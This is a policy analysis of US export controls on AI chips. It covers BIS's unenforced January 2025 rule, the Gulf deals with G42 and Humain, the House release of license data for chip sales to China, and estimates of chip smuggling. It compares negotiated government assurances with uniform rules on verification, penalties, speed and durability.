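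The Congressional Review Act exempts an agency's internal procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. In 2024 GAO applied this exemption when the Education Department temporarily suspended penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, because the borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to build up. In January 2026 GAO found that the exemption did not apply when a regulator stopped requiring some credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees, because that change removed a duty altogether.

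GAO found that BIS's order was more like the credit union case because, in practice, exporters no longer had to meet the new licensing and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department also weakened its own argument by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO sided with the Commerce Department on the planned repeal, which did not yet count as a rule because the department had taken no final action. In January 2026, more than eight months after promising the repeal, the department told GAO that it had not taken the steps needed to complete it.

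The decision meant that the January 2025 rule was still the law and that BIS had not validly suspended it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule and to weigh the risk of penalties. The limitation period is five years, so an official could in theory bring a case in 2030 over a shipment made in June 2025. A company that had relied on BIS's announcement would have a strong defense, but its lawyers could not rule out the risk, and a bank or a buyer of the company might ask about it.

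The decision did not force BIS to do anything. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, which under Senate practice can allow a fast-track vote. But a resolution overturning the non-enforcement policy would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. BIS continued not to enforce the rule until repealing it six months later.

The Congressional Review Act would also have been little help to Congress in reviewing the Gulf deals. The act excludes rules of "particular applicability", which address a named organization and its specific circumstances, so it almost certainly would not cover an individual license for G42. Congress could still claim the right to review BIS's general decision not to enforce the January 2025 rule.

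### The House release of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power to publish confidential license information. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee described the release as the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The records covered licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese companies under the policy BIS published in January 2026.

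Companies had asked to export 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) breaks down part of the total:

- Tencent: 150,000
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

All four companies, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some Chinese buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

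The records also let outsiders examine the quality of the applications. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chair, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. This doesn't prove that either firm smuggled anything, and Mast was unsure whether BIS had approved sales to them. But a rating that is the same on every application can't help officials tell risky sales from safe ones.

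Defenders of the policy found support in the same records. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon noted that BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be "approving everything they got willy nilly". Before the release, outsiders could read the policy but could not tell whether BIS applied it strictly.

The release contains much less about what reached China. BIS's summary, dated May 11, was six months old and marked the licenses "approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200s and related chips in China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping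 H200s to China.

News reports on the release give quantities and buyers, but not the "strict conditions" that Nvidia said came with its licenses. Mast's committee chose to publish records about China, not the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, when the administration was already under pressure over chip smuggling. It could use the same power to publish records on the Gulf licenses if a majority wanted to.

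Disclosure did not immediately change policy. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported the following day that Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on sales of Nvidia's older chips to China. By then BIS had made its decisions, and companies had shipped some of the chips.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the information in a license is commercially sensitive. If BIS published Humain's licenses in full, AMD might learn how many chips Nvidia expected to sell to Humain and at what price, and could adjust its own offer. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected competitors to read their applications. That would be a serious problem, because BIS relies heavily on the information applicants provide.

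Security plans can be sensitive too. A thief would benefit from knowing when auditors count the servers in Abu Dhabi, where the cameras are and how long a missing chip might go unnoticed. A company that wanted to rent chips through a front could use a detailed description of the customer checks to prepare its paperwork.

Both governments also have diplomatic reasons to keep the terms private. The Emirates might more readily agree to remove a Chinese supplier or admit American inspectors if the terms were not published for Beijing to see. American negotiators may worry that Qatar would demand the same terms if it knew what the Emirates got.

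These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not every security requirement. BIS's January 2026 policy for China requires sellers to screen remote users and describe a site's physical security, but the policy itself doesn't disclose any site's floor plan. The standard reportedly applied to G42, SP 800-53, is already public, so naming the required level of protection would reveal little. Diplomatic embarrassment is a much weaker reason to withhold a text from Congress, which can receive it confidentially.

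The United States already shares sensitive terms with Congress in other dealings with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* describes a document on nuclear safeguards that the administration submitted to Congress in August 2026. The document includes details of the information and access Saudi Arabia will give international inspectors.

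### Proposals for more disclosure

In a January 2026 memo that strongly supports the deals, the Middle East Institute proposed that the Commerce Department publish the security requirements for G42 and Humain. Its argument is mainly commercial. Chipmakers and data center operators would know what they had to build, and other countries could prepare to meet the same standards. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the standards were strict. To show whether G42 was following them, the department would also need to publish at least a summary of the audits.

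Congress could adopt rules for chip exports like those for arms sales. In January 2025 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency notified Congress of a possible sale of lightweight torpedoes to Saudi Arabia and posted the item and its estimated cost, $78.5 million. The Commerce Department announced its approval of 35,000 chips for Humain only after granting it, and gave no price. At $40,000 per GPU, those chips would cost about $1.4 billion, nearly 18 times as much as the torpedoes. Congress could require advance notice of orders above, say, 10,000 GPUs, which would cover the large Gulf purchases without burdening a university that wanted 200.

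The Cato Institute regards reporting as a poor substitute for congressional consent. Requiring consent would give legislators real control over the terms, but it could delay deals for months or let unrelated disputes hold them up. Delays would hurt AI chip deals because newer chips soon overtake the ones being sold. A short review period in which Congress could object would be a more practical compromise.

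A smaller change would extend the existing report on blacklisted organizations to large chip buyers in every country to which chip exports require a license. Congress would then receive the results of inspections at Humain without asking. G42 would need separate treatment because it can currently buy chips without a license.

BIS could also publish the number of chips delivered to each country. That would show, for example, how many of the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 had arrived. In a country with one dominant buyer, a national total would nearly reveal that company's orders, but BIS could reduce the commercial harm by publishing the figures after a six-month delay.

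## Whether negotiated assurances are stronger or weaker than uniform rules

Uniform rules have so far covered more countries than negotiated assurances and treated them more consistently. Assurances could allow closer inspection, because a government can open its data centers to American officials. They could also carry a much heavier penalty, because that government could lose its whole future supply of chips. There is little public evidence that the Gulf agreements have worked that way. Most of the known smuggling ran through countries that had never given assurances, so those cases don't show whether assurances prevent smuggling.

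### One order under four regimes

Suppose an Indian cloud company with no Chinese owner wants 100,000 GB300s for a data center in Saudi Arabia. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) equates a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, with about 2.5 H100s. If a GB300 counts for at least as much, the order equals 250,000 H100s or more.

That is five times Saudi Arabia's basic national allowance under the January 2025 rule, and two and a half times the most the kingdom could have received by giving assurances. BIS would have refused an ordinary license for so many chips. The company would instead have needed validated status, which allowed one operator the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. It would have had to meet published security standards, which were to take effect on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department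 of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Malaysia was in the same group of countries, so the company would have faced the same ceiling and standards there.

Under a Gulf-style deal, the company would need a license with confidential conditions. BIS would probably expect assurances from the Saudi government, and American officials might also ask for investment. The company could not look up how many chips it might get, so its best guide would be Humain's approval, which covered about a third as many.

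If the company had moved the project to Malaysia before November 19, 2026, it would have needed no license and could simply have placed the order, worth about $4 billion at an assumed $40,000 per GPU.

| Regime | Site in Saudi Arabia | Site in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule (never enforced) | Validated status under published security standards | The same |
| Gulf-style deal | License with confidential conditions, Saudi assurances and perhaps investment | No license, and so no deal, until November 2026 |
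| March 2026 draft (withdrawn) | License and government assurances | The same |
| November 2026 rule | License | License |

The order is exactly at the upper limit of the March 2026 draft's tier for government assurances. One more chip could have added visits by American officials to the requirements. If BIS had counted computing power instead of chips, 250,000 H100 equivalents would have put the company in the highest tier, which required investment or security guarantees.

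Under the November 2026 rule, the company's choice of customers matters in both countries. The threshold for serving Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, equals only about 300 of its 100,000 GPUs. If the company knows when it orders that it will rent more than that to a Chinese developer, the supplier also needs a license under the data center control.

### Coverage and consistency

The Malaysian half of this example is the strongest argument for uniform rules, because such rules can cover a country whose government has given no assurances. The United States gets assurances mainly from governments whose companies need licenses. In 2025 those were the Gulf states, not the countries where most known smuggling took place.

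The Gulf deals restricted one activity that the general rules mostly did not. According to Just Security, BIS's license conditions limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the Emirates. But those limits no longer applied to G42's new purchases once BIS dropped the license requirement for them in July 2026. Unless an unpublished agreement replaced the limits, Chinese customers could use G42's new chips remotely for about four months with little restriction beyond the general ban on certain end uses and blacklisted users. The November 2026 rule then restricted such access worldwide, closing a gap that the special arrangement for G42 had opened.

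Uniform rules also have the advantage of consistency. In November 2025, G42 and Humain got the same limit on the same day. Eight months later, G42 needed no license and Humain still did, and BIS published no security comparison that would explain the difference. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the Emirates.

Differences in terms between countries affect enforcement as well as fairness. A smuggler can choose where to set up a company, so strict terms in Abu Dhabi are of limited use if the same servers are easier to buy in Bangkok. The November 2026 rule is also inconsistent, since it exempts American-owned data centers in the five listed countries, but companies can at least see the exemption and object to it in their comments.

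### How precise the duties are

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed the security terms they thought a good deal should contain. Companies receiving large numbers of chips should:

- cut their ties to Chinese owners and suppliers
- meet the cybersecurity level the US government requires of contractors that handle unclassified data
- stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely
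- get American permission before moving chips to anyone else
- report regularly on the chips' location

Officials have mentioned cybersecurity, remote access and reporting in describing the Gulf terms, but have not given enough detail to show whether the terms meet this standard. Ordinary export rules already required permission for many resales.

Chinese ownership shows why exact wording matters. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the assets passed to a new investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs G42. G42 could truthfully say it had sold its Chinese holdings even though its chairman still controlled them. BIS's published rule on Chinese-owned buyers avoids a similar problem by using a company's ultimate parent,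 rather than its immediate owner, to determine ownership.

Supporters of the deals believe that the confidential terms are tougher than a general rule would be. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, reports that Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, praised the agency for replacing countrywide caps with what she called more stringent case-by-case requirements. She may be right, because a license for a single site can name its rooms, staff and permitted customers, which no worldwide regulation could do. But the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has called on BIS to clarify what Saudi and Emirati firms have to do. Until BIS does so, published rules have the advantage here, because outsiders can show that their terms are precise.

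### Verification

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that large AI systems are hard to smuggle and easy to check. He said the newest equipment is about 2.4 meters tall and weighs 1,600 kilograms, so the United States only had to "send an inspector to a data centre and they can count the racks". Combs reports in *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* that Sacks called this "trust-but-verify" and described fears of smuggling as "blown wildly out of proportion".

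He is right that counting is practical. A standard arrangement for GB300s is 72 GPUs per rack, so the example order of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. A small team could count those in a day or two.

Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips at its sites can reveal possible diversion. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But it is too large to dismiss fears of diversion as wildly exaggerated until someone accounts for the chips.

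American officials took a while to inspect Megaspeed. The company was founded in 2023, and the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. BIS agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean law enforcement in June 2025, the same month that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Singapore had not signed a Gulf-style deal, so American inspectors can evidently get into a data center without one. But they still need the local authorities to cooperate, and a government that has promised inspections in advance can't easily refuse or delay them.

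BIS also has few people to send. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers often covered several countries each, and dozens of countries had none, according to a House bill introduced that summer and described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). A year later, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, put the number of enforcement officials abroad at 25 and asked Congress for enough money to station 65. The counts of 12 and 25 may not include exactly the same jobs. Even 65 people would have to monitor all controlled exports, including machine tools and missile parts as well as chips.

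CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. BIS could require such proof every few months as a condition of a license, or write the requirement into a regulation for all buyers, so the software could support either negotiated assurances or uniform rules. Neither the software nor a rack count would identify a Chinese company renting the chips through a front company.

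In principle, assurances do best on verification. A government can promise to admit inspectors and to have its own customs officers help them, whereas BIS can't impose either on a foreign state by regulation. There are no public inspection results from Abu Dhabi to confirm this advantage.

### Penalties and deterrence

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the chance of detection by the loss if caught. If the result is larger than the gain from cheating, a company that cares only about money should comply.

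Suppose a company has $100 million of servers and can sell them in China for $150 million. That price is at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, which puts black market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. BIS can fine the company up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine is $50 million, just enough to cancel out the gain. At the higher black market price, the company gains $100 million, so smuggling is profitable even after subtracting the expected fine.

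An assurance adds a third number to the formula, the chance that the United States carries out its threat. In the table, a country's future chip supply is worth $5 billion to it. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Chance the US imposes it | Loss if imposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine on the company | 25% | 100% | $200 million | $50 million |
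| Full cutoff, threat widely believed | 25% | 50% | $5 billion | $625 million |
| Full cutoff, threat widely doubted | 25% | 2% | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Delay of one large order | 25% | 60% | $500 million | $75 million |

On these numbers, the threat of a full cutoff deters more than the fine if the government believes there is more than a 4% chance that the United States would carry it out. Delaying one order costs a tenth as much as a full cutoff, but it deters better than a cutoff that hardly anyone expects. American officials would therefore benefit from having smaller penalties ready. No official has described graduated penalties in the Gulf deals.

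The formula doesn't account for the fact that a fine falls on the smuggling company, while a cutoff falls on the whole country. A trader who plans to close the business next month has no reason to care about Saudi Arabia's chip supply in 2028. The Saudi government does care, so it has a reason to inspect warehouses and prosecute traders. If it raises the chance of detection from 25% to 50%, the expected fine doubles to $100 million. Assurances and ordinary penalties therefore work best together, especially since BIS may never collect a fine from a shell company with no assets. In that case, prison is the greater threat, if the smuggler is somewhere the United States can arrest him or have him extradited.

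Assurances should deter state-backed companies such as G42 and Humain better than they deter small traders, because these companies and their governments largely share the loss.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to cut off future licenses the strongest tool the United States has, because AI chips last only three to five years. The threat works slowly, however, because a data center operator with new chips could keep running them for years after a cutoff. The cutoff would hurt the operator mainly as those chips wore out and its competitors bought better ones.

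There is no public case of the United States cutting off a Gulf buyer under the new agreements. The best evidence that it might is the November 2026 rule, in which BIS imposed license requirements on five friendly countries. But the rule exempted American-owned data centers, so it cost American companies less than a full cutoff would. BIS has also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, so a country can lose its favorable status under a general rule without having signed anything. This removes part of the advantage that assurances had.

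### Estimates of smuggling to China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, but the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled two routes. In one, shell companies bought small lots from resellers and sent them on. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers bought large volumes directly from server makers and diverted part of them. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on known cases, then ran many simulations with different values.

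Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated a total of 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached it by combining two calculations:

- It added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
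- It multiplied the number of dealers in China's black market by the number of chips each one probably sold, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. The median was about 700,000.

The two results are fairly close, which is reassuring, but the assumptions behind them are loose. Epoch AI estimated that investigators and journalists had detected perhaps a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the black market, it reused some of CNAS's figures on dealers, so the two organizations' estimates are not independent.

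Two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, also account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. Courts have not established the facts in either case. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the list would shrink by nearly two-fifths, a possibility Epoch AI allowed for in its model.

According to Epoch AI, the number of smuggled chips rose from about 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, when BIS abandoned the January 2025 rule. The Gulf deals did not cause this increase, because very few chips had arrived under them by the end of 2025. Just Security reports that Humain received some Blackwell chips that December, and the Emirates' first batch came in 2026. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, because Chinese buyers looked for other sources after the United States restricted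 sales of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for China, in April 2025.

Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, most of which was legal until November 2026.

### Prosecutions and smuggling routes

Between Trump's return to office and November 17, 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The Supermicro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, and allege that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. According to the indictment, the front company lacked the space to store or use the machines it was buying. A visit to its premises might have exposed the scheme early.

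EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes similar methods in several prosecutions, including companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. CNAS reports that some smugglers marked their shipments as tea or toys.

Penalties have also risen. Kessler told Congress that BIS imposed $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But most of the money has little to do with smuggled AI chips. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in semiconductor penalties and forfeitures over twelve months, more than four-fifths of it from Applied Materials, which sold chip-making equipment, and Cadence, which sold design software. Fortune also found that smuggling had not stopped.

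Kessler himself said that enforcement was "spread too thin". He asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual enforcement spending at the time.

The known routes mostly ran through countries without assurances on chips:

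| Transit country | License needed for the most capable chips in 2025 | Assurance on guarding chips | Evidence of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No | None in force | Shipment records; Megaspeed's missing GPUs |
| Singapore | No | None known | Local arrests over $390 million of servers |
| India | No | None known | Shipment records |
| Vietnam | Yes | None known | Shipment records |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | From May 2025 | One unnamed source, from before the assurance |

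C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be fewer than 450 chips. Presumably few smugglers declare their goods accurately, so the records are better evidence of routes than of volume.

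The table is weak evidence that assurances work, because the Emirates' assurance was new and few chips had arrived under it. Malaysia and Singapore also import enormous numbers of servers, which gives smugglers more to steal and better cover. Investigators have also concentrated on Southeast Asia, and they find more cases where they look.

The evidence suggests that smugglers prefer to buy where they need no license. This supports a general license requirement for high-risk countries, whether or not their governments also give assurances. Licenses have limits, though, since chips passed through Vietnam even while it was on the license list. A better test of assurances would compare Saudi Arabia and Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. Chip exports to both countries now require licenses, but only Saudi Arabia has a chip deal with the United States. Researchers would need to know how many chips each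 country imported and how often inspectors visited, and BIS does not publish either figure.

### Speed

A uniform rule is much faster than any negotiation for buyers who need no license. A German company can order 5,000 chips today, while the first announced delivery to the Emirates came about a year after the framework.

For everyone else, whether negotiated assurances are stronger than uniform rules depends on BIS's staff. Transport Topics cites industry figures showing that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average for all BIS licenses in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed that greater control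 had caused a backlog and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. In July 2026 the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time.

The staff losses are a particular problem for negotiated arrangements because somebody has to negotiate each agreement, write the license conditions and read the reports. BIS's International Policy Office, which was set up to handle country-specific policy and cooperation with allies, was completely vacant in the spring of 2026, according to several of Bloomberg's sources. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the failure to invest in the bureau "a horrible case of being penny-wise and pound-foolish".

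The November 2026 rule will add to the workload, because BIS now has to review applications from five more countries and from data centers with Chinese customers. A uniform rule that requires a license for each sale can easily become as slow as a negotiated deal.

### Survival under a new administration

The January 2025 rule shows how fragile a uniform rule can be, since the next administration shelved it with only a press release.

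Older rules were more durable. The October 2023 license requirements for the Gulf states and for Chinese-owned buyers survived the change of president, even though the new administration disliked much of its predecessor's export policy. Companies had adapted to these requirements by 2025 but had not yet had to comply with the January 2025 rule. The requirements were also useful to the new administration, which would otherwise have had no licenses to offer the Gulf governments.

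The presidency has not changed hands since the terms were negotiated, but G42's terms changed a great deal within eight months under the same president. Just Security warns that the July 2026 decision to ease controls on the Emirates may be vulnerable if American leadership or relations in the region change. It also expected closer scrutiny of the Gulf deals if Congress changed hands, and Democrats won control in November 2026.

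A president who takes office in January 2029 could not recall chips already in Abu Dhabi. But many of the chips delivered in 2026 would be near the end of their three-to-five-year lifespan, and their owners would want replacements, which would put the new administration in a good position to demand different terms or return to a general rule. Overall, this test slightly favors uniform rules, provided that companies have had time to adjust to them before the administration changes.

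### The dispute over the Gulf deals

Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in The Washington Post in July 2025 that moving so many advanced data centers to a conflict-prone region would be "a major unforced error" and hard to reverse. Sacks replied that the Gulf states were long-standing partners who would honor their security agreement, and that Huawei would fill the gap if American companies stayed away. Ambassador Al Otaiba also called his country a trusted partner and said the two governments were working "to get chips moving".

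Events have since supported Chivvis and Winter-Levy's view that the location is dangerous. Iranian missiles and drones struck data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates in 2026, and Just Security wrote that summer that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. No security agreement about chips could have prevented the strikes, and a uniform rule that allowed the same number of chips would have left the data centers just as exposed. A ceiling on the number of chips in any one country would have limited the damage.

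Sacks's argument about Huawei is weaker than it sounds. According to Lawfare, American controls on chip-making tools limit the quality and number of chips Chinese companies can produce, so only the United States could supply the Gulf with high-end chips in large numbers. If that is still true, the Gulf governments would have found it hard to refuse a deal, and American negotiators could have asked for more.

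Scale is a large part of the disagreement. Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted in Combs's *UAE chip deal*, calculated that the whole Abu Dhabi campus could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on the way to building the most advanced data centers. G42's approval for 35,000 GB300s, or roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents, was well below that level, but the July 2026 rule sets no limit.

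Sacks also answered this by saying that American cloud companies would own and run "the vast majority of the compute", according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. That would help, because American owners are easier to punish. But the July rule does not require any particular split between G42 and American companies, so the protection depends on what they choose to build.

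In May 2025, the Republican-led House Select Committee on China warned that chip deals with Gulf nations "without a new chip rule in place" would give China a weakness to exploit. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the Emirati agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion". But those guarantees could not prevent the diversion of chips in Malaysia, and the committee had to wait eighteen months for a general rule that did more to prevent it.

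Saif Khan, by contrast, objected that the March 2026 draft covered too many countries and looked like a means of bargaining with allies. The Commerce Department's praise for its Middle East agreements does not explain why Germany or Japan would need a license. The November 2026 rule largely met Khan's objection by leaving most allies out, although the department never conceded the point.
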